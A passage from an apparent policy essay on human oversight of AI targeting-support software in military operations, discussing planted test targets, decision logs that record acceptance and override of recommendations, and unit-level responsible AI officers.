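No published account of Maven or the Indian and Chinese tools shows a command planting test targets in live operations. A planted target that passes beyond the test could lead to a real attack. The safest place to run such a test is a copy of the system that cannot send orders. If a command uses live queues, the software should remove each planted target before anyone can assign a weapon to it.

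Seven extra cases a day would take little time. But if every planted target is a hospital with a red cross on its roof, staff may learn to recognize the planted cases rather than the software's mistakes. They may also relax once they have caught the seventh one each day. Evaluators would have to vary the number of planted cases and model them on errors the software actually makes.

### Logs of acceptance and override

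A log is meant to show later whether officers examined the system's advice. It can record when an officer opened a recommendation, which images they viewed, what they decided and why. The Vincennes inquiry shows why it matters to record what people viewed as well as the system's data, because the ship's tapes preserved the airliner's altitude but not what the captain had looked up.

Setting a target for overrides would not help, because a commander who wants to see 10 per cent of recommendations overruled may get officers who reject every tenth one. Comparing each decision with what analysts later find at the site is more useful. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve the model's written reasoning, which investigators should treat only as a lead.

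The software can record most of this automatically. People will save time on the written reason by pasting "consistent with intelligence" into every entry. Many systems would probably require a reason only for an override, which would make accepting the advice the quickest choice. Officers should have to give a reason whether they accept the advice or override it.

Somebody must then read the log. CSET proposes that each unit appoint a responsible AI officer to record incidents and report them up the chain of command, much as the services already report accidents. That officer would need access to strike assessments and a way to report outside the command, so that findings don't stay with a handful of people, as they did after Minab.
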